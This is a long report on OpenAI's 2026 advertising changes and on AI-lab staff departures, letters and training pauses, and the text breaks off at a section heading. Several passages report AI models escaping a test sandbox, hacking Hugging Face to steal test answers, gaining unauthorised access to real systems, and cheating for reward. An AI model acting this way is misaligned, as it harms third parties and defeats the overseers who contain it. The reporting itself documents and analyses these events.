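The US privacy policy that OpenAI published on April 30 includes two changes to how the company handles personal data. One concerns ads that other companies show inside ChatGPT, and the other concerns ads for OpenAI's own products on other companies' websites. Press reports often mixed the two together.

The main change inside ChatGPT was that OpenAI could now learn what people bought from advertisers. It wrote in the policy that advertisers and other data partners might send it data, such as "information about purchases you make from these advertisers," to help measure and improve the ads it showed to Free and Go users. Earlier versions had no such sentence, according to PPC Land. OpenAI also listed personalizing and measuring ads as a separate use of personal data for the first time.

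During the spring and summer, OpenAI introduced measurement tools that let it tell advertisers which clicks on ChatGPT ads led to sales. Advertisers who pay for results want this information. In February, if someone asked ChatGPT about a camping trip, clicked on an ad for tents and bought a tent the next day, OpenAI could count the click but had no regular way to find out about the sale.

OpenAI has two main tools for tracking whether ads lead to sales, the Pixel and the Conversions API. The Pixel is a small piece of code on a shop's website that sends OpenAI a signal when a visitor buys something. With the Conversions API, the shop's own computers send the same kind of information directly. OpenAI can then match the sale to an earlier click and record a "conversion", which means the visitor did what the advertiser wanted. It can use many of these matches to work out which ads are most likely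 to lead to a sale, and in what kind of conversation.

The order of events suggests that OpenAI prepared the policy for these tools. In late March, OpenAI was reportedly still developing a pixel. The policy followed at the end of April, and expanded measurement tools came five days later. By the end of August, OpenAI had called the Pixel and the Conversions API "important foundations" of its ad system, and in most campaigns advertisers were paying per click or bidding for a particular outcome.

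OpenAI already knew what users discussed and which ads they clicked, and it can now connect both to what they bought. These changes do not involve giving conversations to advertisers. PPC Land notes that the policy does not specify which kinds of purchase data OpenAI receives or how long it keeps them.

The second change lets OpenAI share limited information with marketing partners so that they can promote its products on other websites. An OpenAI spokesperson told the trade magazine Adweek that marketers never receive conversations, though OpenAI may give them an identifying number for a person's cookie or device. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*, which quotes the statement, adds that the sharing applies to users who do not opt out.

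A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a browser when it returns. If OpenAI passes a cookie's number to a marketing partner, the partner can recognise the same browser on a news site and show it an ad for a ChatGPT subscription. No outside advertiser is involved. The sharing is on by default, but people in the United States can turn it off through their account settings, the website's cookie controls or a browser signal called Global Privacy Control.

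EMARKETER calls the new policy a departure from OpenAI's promise that it would "never sell" users' data to advertisers, but concedes that the policy does not authorize sales. OpenAI says it does not sell personal data, and some US state laws treat sharing data for targeted advertising separately from selling it, with its own right to opt out. Still, anyone who took the January promise to mean that no data about them would leave the company for advertising purposes would have been wrong by May.

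### How OpenAI chooses an ad

In October, OpenAI gave more details about its ad system. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets what a user wants over several turns of a conversation, runs an auction and places the winning ad. OpenAI says this system is separate from the model that writes ChatGPT's answers.

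The system first checks whether it may show an ad. The exclusions for age, subscription and sensitive topics apply, as does one for Temporary Chats, which OpenAI does not save. The system then chooses an ad based on the topic of the current conversation and basic context such as language and general location. If personalization is on, it can also draw on ChatGPT's personalized replies, past chats, saved memories and the user's reactions to earlier ads, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

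Advertisers supply the ad's text, a page to link to, and optional "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. A tent shop could give "planning a family camping trip" as a hint. OpenAI treats hints as guidance and does not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation.

If several ads are eligible, they compete in what *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction." In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only about what the runner-up offered. When bids are also weighted by relevance, an advertiser with a less relevant ad has to bid more to win. The guide doesn't give OpenAI's exact formula, but the usual one multiplies each bid by a relevance score.

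Suppose a tent shop bids $3 a click and its ad has a relevance score of 0.8, while a car-rental company bids $5 with a score of 0.4. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the shop 2.4 and the rental company 2.0, so the shop wins. It pays $2.50 for the click, the lowest bid that would have matched the rental company's 2.0. If the rental company raises its bid to $7, it wins with 2.8 and pays $6, although its ad is only half as relevant.

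OpenAI said in February, when Hitzig resigned, that it would show the most relevant ad first, so the tent shop would have come first in both cases. OpenAI's help page now lists "relevance and advertiser bids" among the factors that decide the order, so bids now affect which ad people see first.

Under the new rule, OpenAI can accept a less relevant ad because the advertiser paid more for it. This is reasonable to defend on the grounds that a high bid is some evidence that users want the product, because a company usually bids more when it expects more people to buy. The weighting also makes it expensive to push an irrelevant ad into a conversation. But a high bid can equally reflect a large profit margin, which is not evidence that the ad is useful to the reader.

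OpenAI has also been testing ad units that contain several advertisers. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* says the test covered a small subset of ads and that OpenAI would sell the spots by second-price auction. This lets OpenAI sell more ads without adding another ad unit to the screen.

### The five principles after ten months

OpenAI still publishes all five of its ads principles, though in a shorter form than in January. It is harder to say whether the company has followed them, and the answer varies by principle.

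Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has kept its promise of "mission alignment", which is to pursue ads only in support of its mission. The company has kept a free version of ChatGPT, which more than a billion people now use each week, and ads help pay for it. But a company with no interest in its mission would also want an audience that large for its ads, so keeping the free version is not evidence of OpenAI's motives.

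OpenAI has kept the visible part of its commitment to answer independence by labeling ads and separating them from answers. Nobody outside the company can confirm that ads don't influence what ChatGPT writes. Researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads and count how often each brand appears. That might reveal a large bias, but a slight one would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers.

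This principle may come under more strain. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT. In advertising, "native" usually describes ads that resemble the material around them. OpenAI could still label such ads, but people would find it harder to notice where the answer ended and the ad began.

OpenAI appears to have kept to the wording of its conversation privacy principle, though the protection it gives has narrowed. The company says that advertisers do not see chats and that it never sells user data, and neither of the April 30 changes contradicts that. But the principle restricts only what advertisers receive, so it did not stop OpenAI from collecting purchase records or using them to sell more ads.

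Advertisers can also learn more than they could in February. OpenAI's help page for users still describes their reports as totals "such as views and clicks", but its guide for advertisers adds conversions and says that advertisers can put tracking codes in the links behind their ads. A law firm could run one set of ads with hints about divorce and another with hints about debt, each with its own code. When someone clicked, the firm would have a good clue to what that person had been discussing, and if the person then filled in a contact form, the firm could attach the clue to a name. A promise to keep conversations private does not prevent this, though the clue would be imperfect because the hints only guide the matching. Search advertising has long worked in much the same way.

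OpenAI has kept its promise of choice and control. People can turn off personalization, delete their ad data or pay for a plan without ads. OpenAI's current summary of that principle also includes a free option without ads, which makes the option a more formal commitment. But the option seems to have become less attractive. In February OpenAI said that free users who opted out of ads would get fewer daily messages. Its help page now also mentions losing tools such as image generation and deep research, and says that ad-free options may vary "by region and over time." Go subscribers would have to give up their paid subscription to use the free option.

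In its last principle, long-term value, OpenAI promises not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and to put trust and user experience above revenue. Outsiders cannot check the first promise without internal data. The second is hard to reconcile with an auction in which bids affect the order of ads. OpenAI tells advertisers that its system "aims to maximize both advertiser and user value", which gives neither priority. OpenAI could say, though, that it never meant the principle to govern each placement.

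OpenAI's main evidence on this principle is its own report in March of "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and few dismissed ads. This is some evidence that trust held up, since the company can measure its users' behaviour better than anyone else and would be foolish to expand ads if people were leaving over them. But it published no figures and did not explain what it had measured, and its evidence covered only six weeks of a small test in one country. A low dismissal rate may mean only that people ignore ads, as they do on most websites.

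In August, OpenAI said that its measures of trust, relevance and experience had "remained strong." This is a weaker claim than "no impact", because a measure can fall and still be strong. Surveys of current users also leave out anyone who has already quit. OpenAI could answer most of these doubts by withholding ads from a random group of free users and publishing how their trust and use compared with everyone else's, but neither statement included such a comparison.

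Even a good result would not settle Hitzig's main worry, because people cannot lose trust over a change they have not noticed. Few ChatGPT users will know that bids now affect the order of ads or that a shop may report their purchases to OpenAI.

### Where the rules became looser

OpenAI made most of its changes in rules that it had never counted among the five principles.

| Subject | February 2026 | By late October 2026 |
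|---|---|---|
| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers | Logged-out visitors as well |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Depends on relevance and bids, among other factors |
| Where ads appear | Below answers | Below answers and, in a test, while ChatGPT generates an image |
| Topics without ads nearby | "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" | "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics" |
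| What advertisers learn | Totals such as views and clicks | Totals that also include conversions |

Showing ads to logged-out users weakens the protection for children, because OpenAI's age rule covers accounts and a 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in has no account to assess. OpenAI says that ads for logged-out users are suitable for all audiences, and that it shows ads with mature content only to eligible logged-in users. It seems to have accepted that some children will see ads and to have restricted what those ads contain.

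The change on health is small but could be valuable to the company. OpenAI replaced "health" with the narrower "personal health" and dropped the word "regulated". A conversation about someone's own back pain would still be free of ads, but one about how health insurance works might not be. OpenAI also now says some health and financial companies may advertise if they meet strict criteria. It still bans political ads. The new wording may just describe more clearly what OpenAI was already doing, and no published count shows how often ads appear near questions about health.

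OpenAI also said in February that it would build "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting." Its August post lists custom audiences among the tools for reaching the most relevant customers. In most ad systems, a custom audience is a group the advertiser defines from its own data, such as a list of past customers. A minimum size for these groups would be one such guardrail. OpenAI may set one, but the post does not mention it.

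The new position of some ads is directly relevant to Hitzig's prediction because she understood OpenAI to have promised that ads would appear at the bottom of answers. In the image test, an ad with several pictures appears while the user waits and disappears once the image is finished. OpenAI labels the ad and keeps it separate from the image, so OpenAI has broken none of the five principles, but the placement departs from the promise as Hitzig understood it.

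Hitzig's forecast of gradual erosion has held up fairly well. Within about nine months OpenAI had relaxed several rules, each time in a way that could bring in more money, and there had been no scandal or open breach. But the forecast was fairly safe. When the test began, OpenAI said it would add formats, objectives and ways of buying ads over time, and it described several of the rules as applying "during the test". Readers who believed these statements would have expected many of the same changes without any theory about incentives.

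The order of ads is better evidence for Hitzig's view, because OpenAI had presented relevance as a benefit to users and then weighed it against money. The strongest evidence would be a change to one of the principles, but OpenAI has not changed any of them. Her argument also implies that the pressure rises with the money at stake, and ads were still no more than about 6% of OpenAI's revenue in December.

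Advertisers have been pressing for the kind of change Hitzig expected. Days before the $1 billion announcement, ad agencies wrote on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*. OpenAI answered such doubts with selected successes, including an online shop whose ads brought in three times their cost over 28 days. To satisfy unhappy buyers, ad companies usually offer better measurement and closer targeting, both of which require more data about users.

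### How many people would have to leave?

A protest could still have cost the company more than the ads brought in if it had driven enough customers away. A simple calculation gives a rough sense of the scale, though it compares only gross revenue and leaves out the costs of running the ads and serving each subscriber, as well as any future growth.

A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year. At the August run rate of $1 billion, OpenAI would have to lose about 4.2 million subscribers for a full year to cancel the gain from ads. The table repeats the calculation for the later run rates and compares the results with OpenAI's 2025 operating loss of $20.9 billion and its roughly 50 million paying users.

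| Annualized ad revenue | Share of the 2025 operating loss | Subscribers at $20 a month who would bring in the same | Share of 50 million paying users |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5% | 4.2 million | 8% |
| $2 billion | 10% | 8.3 million | 17% |
| $3 billion | 14% | 12.5 million | 25% |

A loss of one paying user in twelve is large but imaginable for a company with strong rivals. By December, about one in six would have had to cancel to match the ad revenue, or one in four at the Cyber Monday rate. An ad business growing this quickly becomes harder to stop each month, so a boycott would have had its best chance in the spring, when the run rate was $100 million and about 420,000 cancellations would have matched it.

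Plus subscribers also had little reason to cancel, because they do not see ads. Free users do, but each brings in only about $1.05 a year at an ad revenue run rate of $1 billion. If 100 million of them had left, OpenAI would have lost about $105 million in annual ad revenue and saved the cost of answering their questions. It would also have lost potential subscribers, which could matter more than the lost ad revenue.

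Go subscribers pay $8 a month in the United States and also see ads. At that price, about 10.4 million subscribers would bring in $1 billion a year. Some might find the ads annoying enough to upgrade to Plus, which would increase OpenAI's revenue. One free user who upgrades to Plus for a year brings in as much as the ads shown to about 230 others.

OpenAI lost about $35 billion from operations in the first nine months of 2026, so giving up $1 billion in ad income would have added little to that year's loss. The prospect of earning $11 billion a year gives the company a stronger reason to defend the ads than the current income does. A protest would have to persuade managers and investors that this larger sum was out of reach, and cancellations by 4.2 million subscribers might do that even if OpenAI could absorb the lost fees.

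### Did her resignation change anything?

The five principles, the labels, the rule on sensitive topics and the free option without ads were among the safeguards already in place before Hitzig's essay appeared, so they were not concessions to it.

Privacy law is a more obvious explanation for some later limits. OpenAI did not initially offer personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, where data-protection law makes it much harder to use personal data for advertising. OpenAI gives no reason on its help page, but regulators are a far more likely cause than Hitzig's resignation. According to PPC Land, US state privacy laws also explain the right to opt out of targeting by OpenAI's marketing partners. OpenAI would have needed these limits even if nobody had resigned.

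The commercial changes mostly suited advertisers, who wanted lower prices, smaller commitments, pay-per-click pricing and proof that ads led to sales. OpenAI provided all of these within a few months. Rivals also had some influence. Competition from Google had delayed the ads in December 2025, before Hitzig left, and Anthropic's ad-free pledge gave OpenAI a reason to keep its ad labels clear.

OpenAI's advertising rollout had one possible delay after February. On May 7 OpenAI said it planned to expand the pilot to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea "in the coming weeks", but it didn't announce the launch there until August 11. It did not explain the gap. Regulators in the five countries, a shortage of sales staff or unfinished software could each explain it, and smaller pilots may have started earlier. Nothing about the timing suggests that Hitzig's essay caused the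 gap, since the essay was already three months old when OpenAI announced the plan.

OpenAI did not mention Hitzig in its running log of the test or in its August post, and neither describes anything like her three remedies. This does little to show that she had no influence, because companies rarely credit a critic when they change course. Her essay could have helped employees who wanted to keep health conversations free of ads, or led managers to drop a more intrusive format before it became public. Only internal documents or the people involved could show whether either happened.

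Her influence on coverage is easier to see. When PPC Land reported OpenAI's privacy policy of April 30, it recalled her warning and called the update "precisely the kind of structural step she described." That slightly overstates the match, because she had predicted that OpenAI would override its own rules, and it had no rule against receiving purchase data. But PPC Land is a trade publication for people who buy ads, so her argument had reached OpenAI's customers as a way to interpret the company's next moves. Even so, tens of thousands of them were buying ads by the end of August.

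## Departures and staff letters from March to September 2026

### OpenAI's Pentagon contract

Caitlin Kalinowski announced on Saturday, March 7, that she had resigned from OpenAI over its new agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI had already tightened the agreement's terms at the start of that week, so her resignation could not have caused the change.

OpenAI's agreement with the Defense Department made its models available inside the department's secure systems, according to Michigan Public (2026). Anthropic had rejected the arrangement. While OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept it, hundreds of their employees signed an open letter calling for limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that officials were "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." The signers hoped to defeat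 that tactic by showing where staff at both companies stood, but OpenAI made a deal.

By March 3, Altman was calling OpenAI's Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). The night before, OpenAI had published new language that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the company's models to surveil Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Altman said the Pentagon had also confirmed that intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The two sides had not yet formally signed the revision (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

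The Pentagon would be breaking an agreement if it ignored the new clause, though the two sides could also agree to delete it. The clause covers only intentional surveillance, so it might not apply to data on Americans that the Pentagon gathered while watching someone else. In his explanation, Altman talked about how the deal had looked. The staff letter and the contrast with Anthropic probably both made it look worse, but nobody has published evidence that separates their effects.

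Kalinowski had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024, according to Oreskovic (2026). Some headlines called her the head of robotics, but The Decoder (2026) corrected its report to say that she was not a researcher and that other people ran the robotics and consumer hardware divisions. She accepted that AI has a role in national security but objected that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", and that OpenAI had announced its Pentagon deal before defining the guardrails. She called this "a governance concern first and foremost" in TechCrunch's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal*.

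OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path" for responsible military uses and ruled out domestic surveillance. It had no plans to replace Kalinowski, according to TechBriefly (2026). OpenAI had little to concede to her, since it could not take back a rushed announcement. If it did not plan to fill her post, it expected to manage without her, so by Belfield's measure of bargaining power she could impose little loss by leaving.

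### Three departures in July

In July, Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Chloé Bakalar left OpenAI or said they would. The press grouped them as safety departures, although none had publicly blamed the company's conduct.

Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, left during a reorganisation that brought safety and research staff closer together. OpenAI said that safety work needed a more direct role in decisions about models and launches. *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) connects Heidecke's exit to that restructuring and not to any stated disagreement. His departure is consistent with the new structure giving safety staff more influence, but also with it putting them under managers with launch dates to meet.

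Achiam had been OpenAI's "chief futurist" since the company closed his mission alignment team in February. He said that he had no single reason for leaving after nearly nine years, had been considering it for a while, and now thought he could pursue OpenAI's mission from outside a leading AI lab. He did not say that the company had sidelined him in February or that this had led him to leave.

Bakalar left OpenAI without an announcement, and her reasons are unknown. She had joined in August 2025 after almost six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist, and she worked on ethical approaches to building models and on debates about machine consciousness. Kanchwala reports that she was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist and that it had no replacement for her, though OpenAI says that several teams share its ethics work. The summary of The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less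 than a year after joining* (2026) places her exit among several "as safety concerns mount". That is accurate, but readers will probably infer that safety concerns caused her exit, and no reported fact supports that. Because she didn't explain her departure publicly, OpenAI had no complaint from her to answer.

### The July letter

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its testing, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

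A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems would then design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. It also said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask any company to slow down at the time.

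By the evening of July 28, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026). By August 2, the count had risen to 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signers were a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (thezvi), puts them at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

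The signatories' seniority was more unusual than their number. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Achiam also signed, as did Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 letter within hours. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Another company's chief executive signed it. The letter was therefore closer to a joint appeal by staff and management than to a protest like the one in 2018, when Google staff who opposed Maven told their chief executive to cancel a contract.

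Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superhuman AI as extremely dangerous, thought the letter was far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a modest or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, somebody would close it at once, and its engineers would look foolish if they began a joint statement by saying how it could improve commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording understated the danger but defended it as necessary to get the signatures. People who thought a slowdown was premature could still sign a request to prepare for one.

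That compromise also let OpenAI and Anthropic endorse the letter without giving anything up. The letter set no date or threshold for slowing down, so the companies could lose something only if the government acted. But by early September the Trump administration had won the support of the G20 countries for lighter regulation of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, and Trump was stressing the need to stay ahead of China.

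### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused training

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had paused some of their training. Some insiders credited the letter, which makes the pauses the year's best candidate for a costly change that staff caused. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) give other reasons.

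| | OpenAI, August 18 | Anthropic, August 31 |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and cybersecurity tests of them |
| For how long | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold | Several weeks; some of the training was still on hold |
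| Stated reason | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities | Incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems or acted without permission online |
| Mention of staff concern | None | The July letter, but only in connection with slowing the whole industry |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for success. Both companies suspected that this training had contributed to the incidents, because a model can learn to get the reward by cheating.

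The order of events also suggests that the incidents were the cause. OpenAI says that it stopped some research uses of its most advanced models immediately after the hack. Mowshowitz, writing the day after the letter appeared, cited a recent podcast in which Altman had already described a partial halt. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had better safeguards. OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

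Before the July incidents and the letter, Anthropic had already made two decisions that slowed some of its work. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them for flaws. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

There is some evidence of staff influence. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the hack, and OpenAI used the letter's word "pacing" to describe its pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an X post by Roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, asking whether the pauses were a "success story" for it. But Roon also hoped that next time the labs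 would act before an "absurd" loss of control, conceding that the incidents had come before the pauses.

The incidents probably caused the pauses, and staff concern may have made them longer or encouraged the companies to describe them more openly. It may not be possible to separate the two causes more sharply. Pachocki was worried, signed the letter and helped run the research that OpenAI paused, so in his case staff concern and management's judgement were the same.

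The cost of the pauses is also hard to estimate. Outside experts estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate the hack, according to Forlini. The higher figure is about 0.1% of the company's operating loss for that quarter. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work, and it mentioned "great cost and delays" without giving a total. The delays could easily have cost more than the computing.

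On August 28, ten days after announcing the pause, OpenAI restarted the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run is for future versions of Astra. The company later told reporters it had begun training a "significantly more powerful" model on that date, presumably in the same run. Calling this a new project is therefore a little misleading, but OpenAI had resumed building the kind of system that worried the signers.

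Meanwhile, OpenAI had isolated its training systems better, expanded its monitoring, and built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding computers instead of solving its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But OpenAI itself set the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them, and no outside body had to agree. Steven Adler, whose warning about the race had gone unanswered in January 2025, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

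### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on Tuesday, September 8, and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. Reports disagree about the day. The Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, says Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer says late Tuesday. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was reporting a colleague's reply by half past midnight in California. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, puts the posts in the evening, Pacific time, when it was already Wednesday in London. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* says Wednesday. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, says Monday, which looks like a mistake.

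Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing toward AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really understood what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, in his view, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build such AI first.

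He also said executives and senior researchers privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press. He thought no company should start such a gamble from its own Slack, the office messaging service. He believed pacing agreements between American labs had become more realistic since the Hugging Face attack, but that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities."

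In his last post, Coxon asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because the work was "happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan interprets this as a call to resign as Coxon did, but researchers can call for different conditions without resigning. Coxon had tried that himself when he signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, six weeks before he left.

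According to paddo, the first post had 169 million views by September 13, about 28 times as many as Leike's farewell in 2024 and well over 100 times as many as Mrinank Sharma's in February. Fewer people than that will have read it, because one person can account for several views and many will have scrolled past.

Critics pointed out that Coxon had only just joined Anthropic. The criticism was fair, although paddo's account gives both a July start and a four-month stay, which cannot both be right. Critics also noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an interview 18 minutes before the thread, so he had clearly planned the publicity. Neither fact affects whether he was right about the companies.

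Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling a superintelligent system and was not clearly on course to find one. He thought the risk from current models was low. His percentage is a personal estimate, though not an unusual one. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance to a similar outcome from loss of control, without Hubinger's ten-year limit.

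Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In his view, developers keep building because of commercial incentives and fear of less careful rivals.

Anthropic officially replied that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Amodei went further on September 13, telling CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A day earlier he had published an essay in favour of pacing, which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", because he accepted the diagnosis but kept the policy. That was a fair judgment in mid-September, but Amodei's statements do make it harder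 for Anthropic to dismiss the danger later if a court or legislature asks about it.

Politicians noticed the posts at once. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting it. In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence and wrote to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD. Both men could now quote Coxon, but no new law or investigation had followed by the middle of the month.

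### Leaving, signing and speaking out from inside

Coxon, the signers of the July letter and Hubinger all warned about the same race, so their cases allow some comparison of the ways staff can protest.

Coxon gave up the most, losing his job and, according to paddo, leaving before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, weeks before the company hoped to go public. The signers risked much less, since some of their bosses had signed too, though the 267 anonymous signatures suggest that not everyone felt safe. Hubinger and Marks risked more than the signers but less than Coxon, because they criticised their employer by name and still had to work there. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made others more cautious about criticising their employers.

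Former employees cannot easily prove what their old colleagues think. Coxon claimed that insiders were privately afraid, and readers had only his word until Hubinger confirmed it and added a number. paddo thinks the thread spread so far because of that confirmation. It may well have helped, but the Hugging Face attack had also made rogue AI a familiar story that summer, and we can't tell from view counts how much each contributed.

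A letter is better at showing how many people agree, which matters when each of them fears being the only one. But its wording has to be acceptable to everyone who signs. More than 1,300 people could sign a request for tools, whereas Coxon could mention a ban because he needed nobody's approval.

Senior staff can also act on their own words. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published "An Alien Mind", an essay arguing that labs had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink found the proposal short of specifics and noted that it came days after OpenAI had launched Astra with confident claims. OpenAI had also restarted its largest training run nine days before the essay. Pachocki has a real say in such decisions, while a junior researcher who disagreed could only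 complain or leave, so readers can fairly judge him by what OpenAI trains next.

### The race argument

Most of these people accept some version of the argument for staying that if careful people stop, less careful people will do the work instead. Anthropic used the same argument when it dropped a pledge to stop training if a model's abilities outran the safety measures. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

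Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two labs score 3 each if both slow down and 1 each if both race, while a lab that races alone scores 4 and its rival scores 0. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1, although both would have preferred 3. If an outside authority could detect racing and impose a penalty of 2, each lab would do better by slowing down. It would score 3 instead of 2 if its rival slowed down, and 0 instead of −1 if its rival raced. The July letter asked for the means to do something similar.

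One resignation does not alter the scores, but the argument for staying depends on a person's job. Hubinger works on making models safe, and a less careful successor could do real harm. Coxon worked on making models more capable. If Anthropic replaced him easily, his exit neither slowed the race nor removed a safeguard. The race argument was therefore a much weaker reason for him to stay than for Hubinger.

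The argument also assumes that one's own company is more careful than the others, which employees of every lab can believe. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, and most of the activity came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. That may only reflect how the institute ran its tests, but it is awkward for a company that justifies competing in the AI race on the grounds that it is more careful.

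Coxon argued that a company should enter such a race only if it is extraordinarily confident that no better course exists, and he thought coordination was a better course. Events that summer gave him a little support. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training for weeks without a formal agreement, and OpenAI's revenue still rose by almost half that quarter. A company could evidently sustain a short, partial pause when its main rival was pausing too. Neither company has tried a long one, and a pact between American labs would leave out the Chinese developers whom the US government most wants to beat. Coxon acknowledged that the world did not seem on track to prevent a global race.

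## Dismissals, share offerings and new rules from October to December 2026

About three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on October 1, and OpenAI publicly defended its decision on October 9. The three had been pressing their case inside the company, which Hirschman calls voice, and did not choose to leave.

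### Why OpenAI fired them

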